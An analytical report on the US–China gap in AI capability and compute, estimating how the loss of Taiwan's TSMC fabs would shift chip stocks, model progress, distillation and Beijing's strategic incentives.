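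Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures the gap between Chinese and American models by how many months earlier an American model reached the same score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 in November 2025, nearly seven months after OpenAI's o3 passed that score in April. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

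A newer Epoch AI comparison covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest of these now come from China. Since January 2026, they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. But Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain would take seven months. Both figures can be right only if closed models improved unusually fast in 2026, so converting points into months at the long-run rate can be off by several months.

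Other analysts give the gap as a percentage of a test score, which makes it look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, the shortfall fell to about 3%, from 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Stanford HAI found a gap of 2.7% in March, when Bloomberg's figure was still several times higher. The two organizations' estimates evidently depend on which tests their analysts chose.

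A shrinking percentage gap in test scores can also hide a growing difference in failure rates. Suppose the best American score on a test rises from 80% to 97% and the best Chinese score rises from 68% to 94%. The Chinese score goes from 15% below the American score to 3% below it, but the Chinese model goes from failing 1.6 times as many tasks as the American model to failing twice as many.

Informed guesses vary just as widely. DeepSeek wrote in its technical report on V4 that the model trailed the frontier by three to six months, according to Lawfare. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) puts Chinese AI three to 12 months behind. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily the gap was two to three months, or about one generation of models.

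### Tests of Kimi K3

The disagreement is clearest over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluation company Arena. On a broader set of tests by Artificial Analysis, it trailed those two models but beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up.

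Release dates seem to support him. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Opus 4.8 came out 49 days before K3 and Fable 5 came out 37 days before it, which would put K3 five to seven weeks behind. But the essay argues that these test results overstate how far K3 had caught up. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* (2026) reaches a similar view and estimates that K3 was at least four months behind overall, and probably six. Mowshowitz adds that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index exactly matched the earlier Chinese trend.

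Government testers found a much larger difference in hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American AI testing bodies, tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target machine. K3 managed none, but it got further on the intermediate steps than GLM-5.2, another leading Chinese model. K3 scored 32% overall, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

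In the second test, models attempted a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, against a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times. The network had no active defenders, and the testers called their results preliminary.

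Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 strong on bounded security tasks, where it was good at turning partial access into a complete attack. This fits with the other results, in which K3 comes close to American models on short, well-defined tasks and falls further behind on long or very hard ones. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, likewise told China Daily that Chinese models were weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use.

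A gap of four to six months therefore seems a fair central estimate for general ability, with a larger gap on the hardest tasks. Even six months is substantial, because the length of software tasks that AI can handle doubles about every four months, according to scaling01. A model six months behind would handle tasks only about a third as long.

### More training and more experiments

Chinese developers' recent troubles show how a shortage of computing power slows AI development. Parekh relays a report that Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centers outside China, and that those chips were vital to training K3. If it loses that access entirely, Moonshot now expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*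 (2026). Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the new US limits on rented chips could delay it until early 2027 or later. Lawfare cites a Chinese tech blogger who blamed a lack of computing power and cash for DeepSeek's decision to make V4 text-only.

Most of this evidence comes from unnamed insiders, and Moonshot's figure is a forecast. Z.AI also had other problems, including tighter American safeguards against copying. Still, in these accounts, less computing power consistently means fewer, later or narrower models.

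American developers could delay the same trouble by taking chips from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. About 72% of the chips are in the United States, so taking over all of them would let those two companies increase their computing power about fourfold. OpenAI's computing power has been growing that much every year, so even this extreme step would sustain normal growth for only about a year. After that, the companies could still train new models, but not with ever more computing power.

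Losing Taiwan's fabs would cut the 2027 growth of the American stock of computing power from about 128% to zero, while growth of the Chinese stock would fall only from 40% to 26%. Over several years, that should narrow the capability gap between American and Chinese models. The gap might not narrow in the first year, because a war would probably also cut Chinese developers off from the foreign data centers where they train some of their best models.

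### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same chips. By estimates in Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scored 126 on the index in March 2023. Kimi K2 Thinking took a fifth as many operations and scored 145 in November 2025. Among American models, GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with perhaps an eighth of the training computation. Better algorithms explain only part of this, since newer models also learn from better data and do more computing when they answer.

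Chinese developers have put a lot of work into efficiency. Language models use a mechanism called attention to relate each piece of text to the others, and the computation this takes rises steeply with the length of the text. A semiconductor analyst told Fortune that Chinese companies had found ways to cut this computation by about a factor of ten (Osmonbekov, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, 2026). *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese research shifted towards compression, more efficient inference and other ways of saving computing power after the 2022 export controls. The timing suggests that the shortage of computing power encouraged this work, but doesn't prove it.

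If TSMC were lost, that experience would help China less than one might expect. Chinese companies publish many of their methods and models, so American developers could copy them for free. American companies have also had less reason to economize, so they probably have more waste to cut. They could also test new ideas on a larger stock of chips. Better algorithms would therefore probably make the gap narrow more slowly, especially if American companies kept their discoveries secret.

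### Learning from the leader

Followers can skip much of the work the leader has already done. They read its papers, hire its staff and use its products. They can also train their own models on answers from the leader's models, a technique called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a simple case from 2024. Researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve an Alibaba model.

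Companies have since done this on a far larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected distillation. The increase may partly reflect better detection.

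Sources disagree about how much Chinese models depend on distillation. Three US security agencies called it the core of six Chinese companies' AI strategy, according to CyberScoop. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Perhaps the most useful estimate came from DeepSeek's researchers in October. They thought that if American companies blocked distillation completely, China's lag behind American models could grow from between three and six months to nine months. If they are right, losing distillation would set Chinese developers back three to six months.

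If American progress slows, China can catch up more easily, but the gap in months may not shrink. Suppose China copies each American advance in six months. When the best American models improve by 14 points a year, China trails by 7 points. If a chip shortage halves that pace, China will soon trail by only 3.5 points, although it will still be six months behind.

Imitation should therefore narrow the gap between American and Chinese models after the loss of TSMC, as long as Chinese developers can still use American models. They probably could during a short blockade. In a war, American companies would have strong reasons to shut them out and publish less. China would keep the papers and models it already had, which would help it catch up with past American work but not with anything new.

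### AI that does AI research

AI companies increasingly use their own models to write code and run experiments. This work requires chips, so the country with more chips can run more AI researchers. With 7.2 times China's computing power on the day of the loss, the United States could run roughly 7.2 times as many, if each needed the same amount of computing power in both countries. The American models would also be better and could take on longer tasks.

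This could keep American progress going even if no new chips arrived. Better models would find better algorithms, which would make the existing chips more productive. The advantage would fade only slowly, because the ratio would still be about 4.5 at its lowest if Taiwan's fabs stopped at the start of 2027.

Nobody can yet say with confidence how strong this effect would be for two countries with fixed stocks of chips. AI systems doing research compete for chips with their own experiments, and each further improvement may be harder to find. China could also copy some of the results. But the effect clearly favors the United States, and it grows with the size of the US lead at the time TSMC is lost. If TSMC stopped production in 2030 instead of 2027, the ratio would start at 16.5 and AI would probably be doing more of the research.

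Automated research could therefore make the gap wider than it is today. But the gap could still be narrower than if TSMC had kept producing, because American AI researchers would then have had far more chips every year.

### The same ratio with opposite results

In both hypothetical cases below, the United States starts 7 points ahead on Epoch AI's index, which is a six-month lead if progress is 14 points a year. The compute ratio stays at 7.2 throughout.

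In the first case, the United States adds just enough chips to hold the ratio steady. Both countries' stocks grow by 26% in the first year, which is a much sharper slowdown for the United States than for China. American progress falls to 7 points a year, while Chinese progress falls only to 12 because Chinese developers can still learn from American models.

In the second case, neither country adds chips. American companies keep their discoveries secret, block distillation and use their larger stock of chips to automate research. The American frontier rises by 10 points a year and the Chinese frontier by 5.

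| Time after the loss | Case 1: points | Case 1: months | Case 2: points | Case 2: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 months | 4.5 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 12 months | 2 | 3.4 | 12 | 13.7 |

In the first case, the gap in months grows slightly before it shrinks. For the first seven months, Chinese developers improve at 12 points a year while working through advances that the Americans made at 14 points a year, before the loss. They then reach the advances that the Americans made after the loss, at 7 points a year, and the gap in months shrinks quickly. An analyst who looked only at the gap in months after half a year might conclude that the loss had helped the United States, even though the difference in ability had already fallen by more than a third.

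The yearly rates are invented, but a model of the capability gap needs rates of this kind. It should at least have separate inputs for how much each country's progress depends on new chips, how much China can copy, and how much AI speeds up research when the stock of chips is fixed.

### The best model and how widely a country can use it

However capable a country's best model is, its stock of chips limits how much work its AI can do at once. RAND suggests thinking of AI systems as virtual employees, whose number depends on computing power. The United States has about one H100-equivalent for every nine people, and China has about one for every 280. Many American chips serve foreign customers, but the difference is so large that China could match the best American model and still have far less AI at work in its economy.

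Cheaper models reduce this disadvantage. The measurement company Larridin found that Chinese models handled about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks reasonably well, at a fifth of the cost of American ones, according to Osmonbekov. Prices also reflect profit margins, though, so they don't directly measure computing power. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on the platform OpenRouter in early October, with about 85 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in 30 days. But many Chinese models are open-weight, so Americans can run them on American chips, and this usage doesn't show how much AI China can run at home.

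If TSMC were lost, both countries would have to divide their chips between developing new models and running existing ones. The United States could protect its lead in models by taking chips away from ordinary users, though this would do some harm to its economy. China could concentrate its chips on one or two developers and come close to the best American model, but most of its companies would not have enough chips.

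Armed forces could also get priority for chips. CNAS judges that Chinese models are already good enough to help with intelligence analysis and planning operations, but that energy use and slow responses have so far kept the Chinese military from using them widely. Such tasks might need only a small share of a country's chips, though others, such as searching for weaknesses in thousands of networks, could use almost any number.

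A weaker model also needs more computing power to get the same result. In the simulated network attack, K3 succeeded in 10% of its attempts and the best American model in 70%. If each attempt were independent, K3 would need about 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, while the American model would need two. With a seventh of the chips and eleven times as many attempts to make for each attack, China could carry out about one such attack for every 80 by the United States, assuming each attempt took the same computing power. The difference could be larger against real defenders, since every failed attempt might give the attacker away.

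## Checking published claims about who would gain

Some authors expect the loss of TSMC to put China ahead of the United States in AI, while others think the United States would keep most of its lead. They often disagree less than they seem to, because they are describing different events. To judge a claim, a reader needs to know which factories stop producing, what the author means by a narrower gap, what period the claim covers, and how many AI chips each country could still make.

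Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China wants to destroy TSMC* relays a claim that China's share of the world's chip capacity would rise from 12% to about a third. That assumes South Korea's fabs stop as well as Taiwan's, and even then China's share would be only 24%. Taiwan has 22% of capacity and South Korea 28%, so China would have 12 of the remaining 50 points. If only Taiwan's fabs stopped, China's share would be about 15%. These shares also cover every kind of chip, so they are weak evidence about AI.

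A 2026 analysis by the news site Domino Theory does count AI chips. It compares Chinese production in 2025, equal to about 160,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, with about 4 million "from the United States". American companies designed those 4 million chips, but TSMC made nearly all of them, so the comparison is fair while TSMC is running but can't be used for the year after it stops. The same analysis puts Huawei's 2025 production at roughly 200,000 Ascend chips, about a quarter of IDC's count.

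Who would gain also depends on what happens to the fabs. The Wall Street Journal's *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026) warns against letting China take control of the industry that the AI race depends on. Domino Theory replies that "a seized TSMC is a destroyed TSMC". If that is right, capturing the fabs would have much the same effect as bombing them.

Four arguments deserve a closer look:

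- Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that an invasion could give China a decisive lead.
- *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the United States might keep much of its advantage.
- The AI researcher Andrew Ng, in *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* (2025), worries that China will stop needing Taiwan first.
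- Sherry Hsiao's September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the AI race has made Taiwan more important to Washington than it has to Beijing.

| Argument | What stops | What changes | Period | Evidence on production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Taiwan's fabs, after an invasion | China overtakes the West | Not stated | China's spending on chipmaking |
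| *Taiwan war timelines* | Taiwan's fabs, probably destroyed | The US keeps part of its advantage | Not stated | General comparison of surviving fabs |
| Ng | Taiwan's fabs, for any reason | The US is more vulnerable than China | Until US fabs can replace Taiwan's | Huawei's systems, one Arizona fab |
| Hsiao | Taiwan's supply chain | American AI suffers | Before the AI race is decided | American firms' Taiwanese suppliers |

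### A decisive Chinese lead

The argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* has six steps:

1. The world depends on Taiwan alone for high-end AI chips.
2. Many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion in the next decade at 10% or more.
3. The West has a decisive advantage in AI chips.
4. China spends as much on its chip industry every year as the entire CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American fabs, so it is in a good position to withstand a shock.
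5. An invasion would therefore damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's.
6. It could reverse the West's advantage and give China a decisive lead, perhaps making it the world's only dominant power.

The first step is still nearly true at the end of 2026, because even the dies made in Arizona go to Taiwan for packaging. The second step is about how likely an invasion is, which doesn't affect who would gain. The third step is right, since the United States has about seven times China's computing power and adds about twenty times as much each year as China does.

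The fourth step measures China's spending rather than its chip output. Despite this spending, China is on course to make only about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, a third of them with foreign memory. Its fabs also need imported parts and chemicals, so it might withstand a war less well than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest.

The fifth step is convincing for new chips, since the United States would at first lose nearly all of its new supply and China would lose about a third. It is less convincing for the ability to use AI, because both countries could keep running the chips they already have.

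The last step doesn't follow from the fifth. A country can lose much more than its rival and still be ahead. Even if TSMC's Arizona fabs stopped too, the United States would have about four times China's computing power. Existing chips count by the paper's standard, because Hendrycks and colleagues write elsewhere in it that power will depend on how capable a country's AI is and how many chips it can run it on.

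Hendrycks and colleagues say only that an invasion "could" reverse the advantage, and they set no deadline. On the most optimistic forecast for Chinese memory, China could match the American stock around the middle of 2031 if the United States added nothing until then. They call for subsidized fabs outside Taiwan, so perhaps they are best read as warning what would happen if nobody built them. But TSMC, Intel and Samsung are all building or running advanced fabs in the United States, and those would also have to fail for China to overtake the United States.

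### An advantage that partly survives

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* mainly warns that a war could start for political reasons before either government takes advanced AI seriously. The post is unsure who would come out ahead, but it gives several reasons the United States might do better than people expect. China also gets many of its chips from Taiwan, and in a war Washington would stop selling it chips and crack down on smuggling. Chinese fabs would probably keep running but aren't very competitive, and the United States would still have TSMC's Arizona fab and Intel.

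The point about China's dependence on Taiwan is the most out of date. By November 2026, export controls and Beijing's own policy had cut off much of China's access to TSMC, so China has less to lose. The point about Arizona is true of dies but not yet of finished chips. The weak output of Chinese fabs is well established, but the post may overstate the chance that they would keep running. If they ran out of an essential foreign part, the American lead would grow instead of shrinking.

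The post cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that the world's processor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Twenty months is too short for production volume to recover, since chips redesigned for Intel or Samsung wouldn't arrive in quantity until about 2029. But Intel and Samsung already run advanced fabs, so 15 years looks much too long.

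In the end, the author wants someone to model how fast American production would grow compared with Chinese production. In the central projection, the ratio never falls below about 60% of its starting level, which fits the guess in the post that the United States might keep "a good portion" of its advantage.

The post also considers a settlement, which most discussions omit. If China blockaded Taiwan or seized some outlying islands, the United States might agree to loosen export controls or give China access to TSMC as part of the deal. The fabs would keep running, but some of their chips would go to China.

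Suppose the United States was going to receive 72% of the AI chips TSMC would have made from 2027, but China received a tenth of those chips and every other customer received a tenth less.

| After three years | US stock (millions) | Chinese stock (millions) | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 274 | 17 | 16.5 |
| Settlement gives China a tenth | 250 | 46 | 5.4 |
| Taiwan's fabs stop | 56 | 11 | 5.2 |

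The settlement would reduce the ratio almost as much as a war that destroyed the fabs, and it would leave China with four times as many chips as the war would. American companies would hardly notice a shortage, which might make the concession easier to agree to.

### Independence from Taiwan

Ng wrote a week after China barred its large technology companies from buying Nvidia chips in September 2025. He took the ban as a sign that China's chip industry had advanced enough to do without chips made in Taiwan. He also mentioned DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a model trained on 1,000 Huawei Ascend chips, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system. American fabs were progressing slowly. He argued that if China stopped depending on Taiwan's chips much sooner than the United States did, a disruption in Taiwan would hurt the United States more and could give China enormous geopolitical influence.

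His evidence was weaker than it looked. Many of the Ascend chips in the CloudMatrix 384 contained dies made by TSMC. And a thousand Ascend chips have less than a hundredth of the computing power needed to train a leading 2025 model in five months.

Ng's conclusion has held up better than his evidence. Now that Huawei has nearly used up its TSMC-made dies, China is close to not needing Taiwan for processors, while the United States can't finish any leading AI chip without Taiwan. But China still depends on other foreign suppliers, since Huawei relies on Korean memory.

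A country that can make chips independently may still not make many. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, China could outproduce the United States in 2027 by making just 1.3 million H100-equivalents. Ng's fear that Chinese companies could account for a large share of the world's chipmaking is more realistic for ordinary chips, where China already has much more capacity.

Hsiao makes a narrower claim that the figures support better. She argues that AI has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing, which wanted unification long before large language models existed. This is clearly true for AI chips, although Epoch AI finds that China's wider economy is more exposed to a chip shortage. She also doubts that American factories will be ready in time, citing shortages of labor and water. President Trump has said he expects the United States to have 50% of chip manufacturing by the end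 of his term in 2029. Even when complete, TSMC's Arizona fabs would have only about 30% of the company's most advanced capacity.

Hsiao fears that the AI race will reach a decisive stage before these factories make much difference. If it does, China's new factories will probably be too late as well. One year after Taiwan's fabs stopped, the United States would still have 5.7 times China's computing power. A race decided early would favor the country that had more chips at the start, so people who expect a short race should worry less about losing TSMC than people who expect a long one.

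### The case that the United States would stay ahead

The most explicit version of this case is a forum post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence). It takes the fictional leading AI companies from *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, and uses a short program to calculate how long each would take to do a fixed amount of computation if an invasion destroyed Taiwan's chip industry. The American company starts in May 2025 with 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations a month, about nine times the Chinese company's 7.2 × 10²⁵.

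In this model, the United States keeps its lead as long as China doesn't steal the American company's best AI system. If China does steal it, the lead shrinks. It falls to three months if the invasion happens in March 2026, or eight months if it happens in November 2026. The later invasion leaves a larger lead because the American company has had more time to add chips.

Both dates have now passed without an invasion, and some of the inputs need updating. The post assumes that production of AI computing power grows about 3.4-fold a year, while Epoch AI has measured growth of 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The post's ratio of nine also compares two companies rather than two countries. But the starting advantage is plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a similar figure for the whole country, tenfold, which is at the top of the reasonable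 range of 5 to 10. That article is about whether safety rules would make the United States lose its lead, so its figure applies to a world where TSMC keeps producing.

The case is strongest as a claim that the United States would stay ahead of China. In all the central projections, it would still have more computing power than China five years after losing TSMC. It would also start with better models and have more chips for automated AI research. The case is much weaker as a claim that the American lead wouldn't shrink. Theft or copying could shrink the lead in models faster than the lead in chips.

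Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, gave the best objection in a 2026 podcast interview. He said that existing computing capacity "pales in comparison" to what companies are about to add, and that without Taiwan, yearly additions at the end of the decade would fall from hundreds of gigawatts to perhaps 10 or 20, using chips made by Intel and Samsung. He also pointed out that chipmaking machines contain chips from Taiwan, so losing it would slow construction of new fabs elsewhere. He thought China would then have a stronger chip supply chain than the rest of the world, in the sense that it does more of the steps itself.

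Patel is right about how much growth the United States would lose, but his figures don't imply that China would overtake it. His lower figure, 10 gigawatts, is about 12 million H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Colossus 2, the same as this report assumes for Intel and Samsung in 2030. China's assumed wartime output of 2.3 million H100-equivalents would need about 5 gigawatts at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site. Even Patel's lower figure is therefore twice China's in gigawatts and five times as much in computing power.

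### Would Beijing have a reason to act?

If Taiwan's fabs stopped at the start of 2027, by the start of 2030 the United States would have about 80% less computing power than it otherwise would, and China about a third less. A Chinese government that cared only about its position relative to the United States might accept that loss.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick give the fullest argument that Beijing might act against Taiwan to slow American AI. Stopping Taiwan's fabs would slow it a lot while the United States depends on them, but less once American plants can finish chips themselves. Chinese leaders who thought they were falling hopelessly behind would therefore have a reason to act soon, probably before 2030. Politics could also push them to act soon. Xi Jinping has ordered the military to be ready to invade by 2027, and the Communist Party congress late that year may be his last as leader.

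China might not need to invade Taiwan to act against TSMC. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that Chinese missiles could easily destroy the fabs, and that doing so would be China's best strategy if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage. He would therefore let Chinese companies buy from Nvidia and TSMC so that China would lose more by attacking, but the American rules of November 2026 did the opposite.

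The projections support the idea that waiting would put China at a disadvantage. Three years after the loss of TSMC, the ratio would be 5.2 if the loss came in 2027 and about 11 if it came in 2030. The projections give less support to the idea that Beijing would attack TSMC to prevent an imminent American breakthrough, because the United States would still have 36 million H100-equivalents running, enough to finish whatever its companies were about to achieve. Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries to sabotage threatening AI projects directly, with cyberattacks or strikes on data centers. Destroying TSMC makes more sense for a government that expects the race to last for years.

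The usual reply is that Beijing doesn't want Taiwan for its chips. Hsiao points out that Beijing's proposed ban on foreign foundries would be odd if China planned to seize TSMC for its production. Yadav, in *Deepseek and Taiwan*, expects the fabs to stop working as soon as a war begins, so China might invade for political reasons but not for chips. The National Interest's *In a Cross-Strait Scenario, Taiwan's Semiconductors are Irrelevant* adds that a captured TSMC would soon lose its technological edge as new chipmakers emerged elsewhere. Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, has said he is "not a true believer in the silicon shield" because Taiwan's geography and democracy mattered before its chips did.

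This is a good answer to the claim that China would invade to gain chips, but not to the claim that it might want to deny them to the United States. A reader of Yadav's post replied that destroying the fabs would make it harder for the West to keep its lead. A Chinese ban on foreign foundries would reduce the harm to China from destroying them, since its companies would no longer be TSMC's customers. Beijing's aims are older than the AI race, but the race could still affect when Beijing acts.

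Some evidence suggests that influential people in China think about TSMC in this context. *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) cites Chen Wenling, a prominent economist and former official who called in 2022 for China to seize TSMC, and Chen Feng, a columnist who described Taiwan's chip industry as a "springboard" for China's economy. McKinney admits that two examples may not settle the matter, and both writers were interested in gaining the industry, not in keeping its chips from the United States. A more threatening hint came in 2025. Domino Theory reports that the day after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, a Chinese embassy posted that a Chinese satellite system was watching the science park where TSMC has its headquarters.

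Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how much weight it gives to any of this. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick acknowledge that Xi may not expect human-level AI soon, and they list reasons for caution, including a fragile economy and corruption scandals in the military. The AI race is probably a secondary motive that could affect when China attacks more than whether it does. If Beijing wants to use Taiwan to catch up in AI, a settlement that gave it some of TSMC's chips would serve it much better than destroying the fabs.

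Chip factories in the United States could raise or lower the risk of war. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, fears that TSMC's investment in Arizona will give the United States a larger economic stake in Taiwan and draw it into a war. The concern in Domino Theory is that the investment will make losing Taiwan's fabs tolerable, which could tempt Beijing to test American resolve. Which of them is right may depend on packaging. Until about 2028, every AI wafer from Arizona makes the United States more dependent on packaging lines in Taiwan. Once American plants can do that work, China would gain less by stopping Taiwan's fabs, but Washington would also have less reason to defend them.
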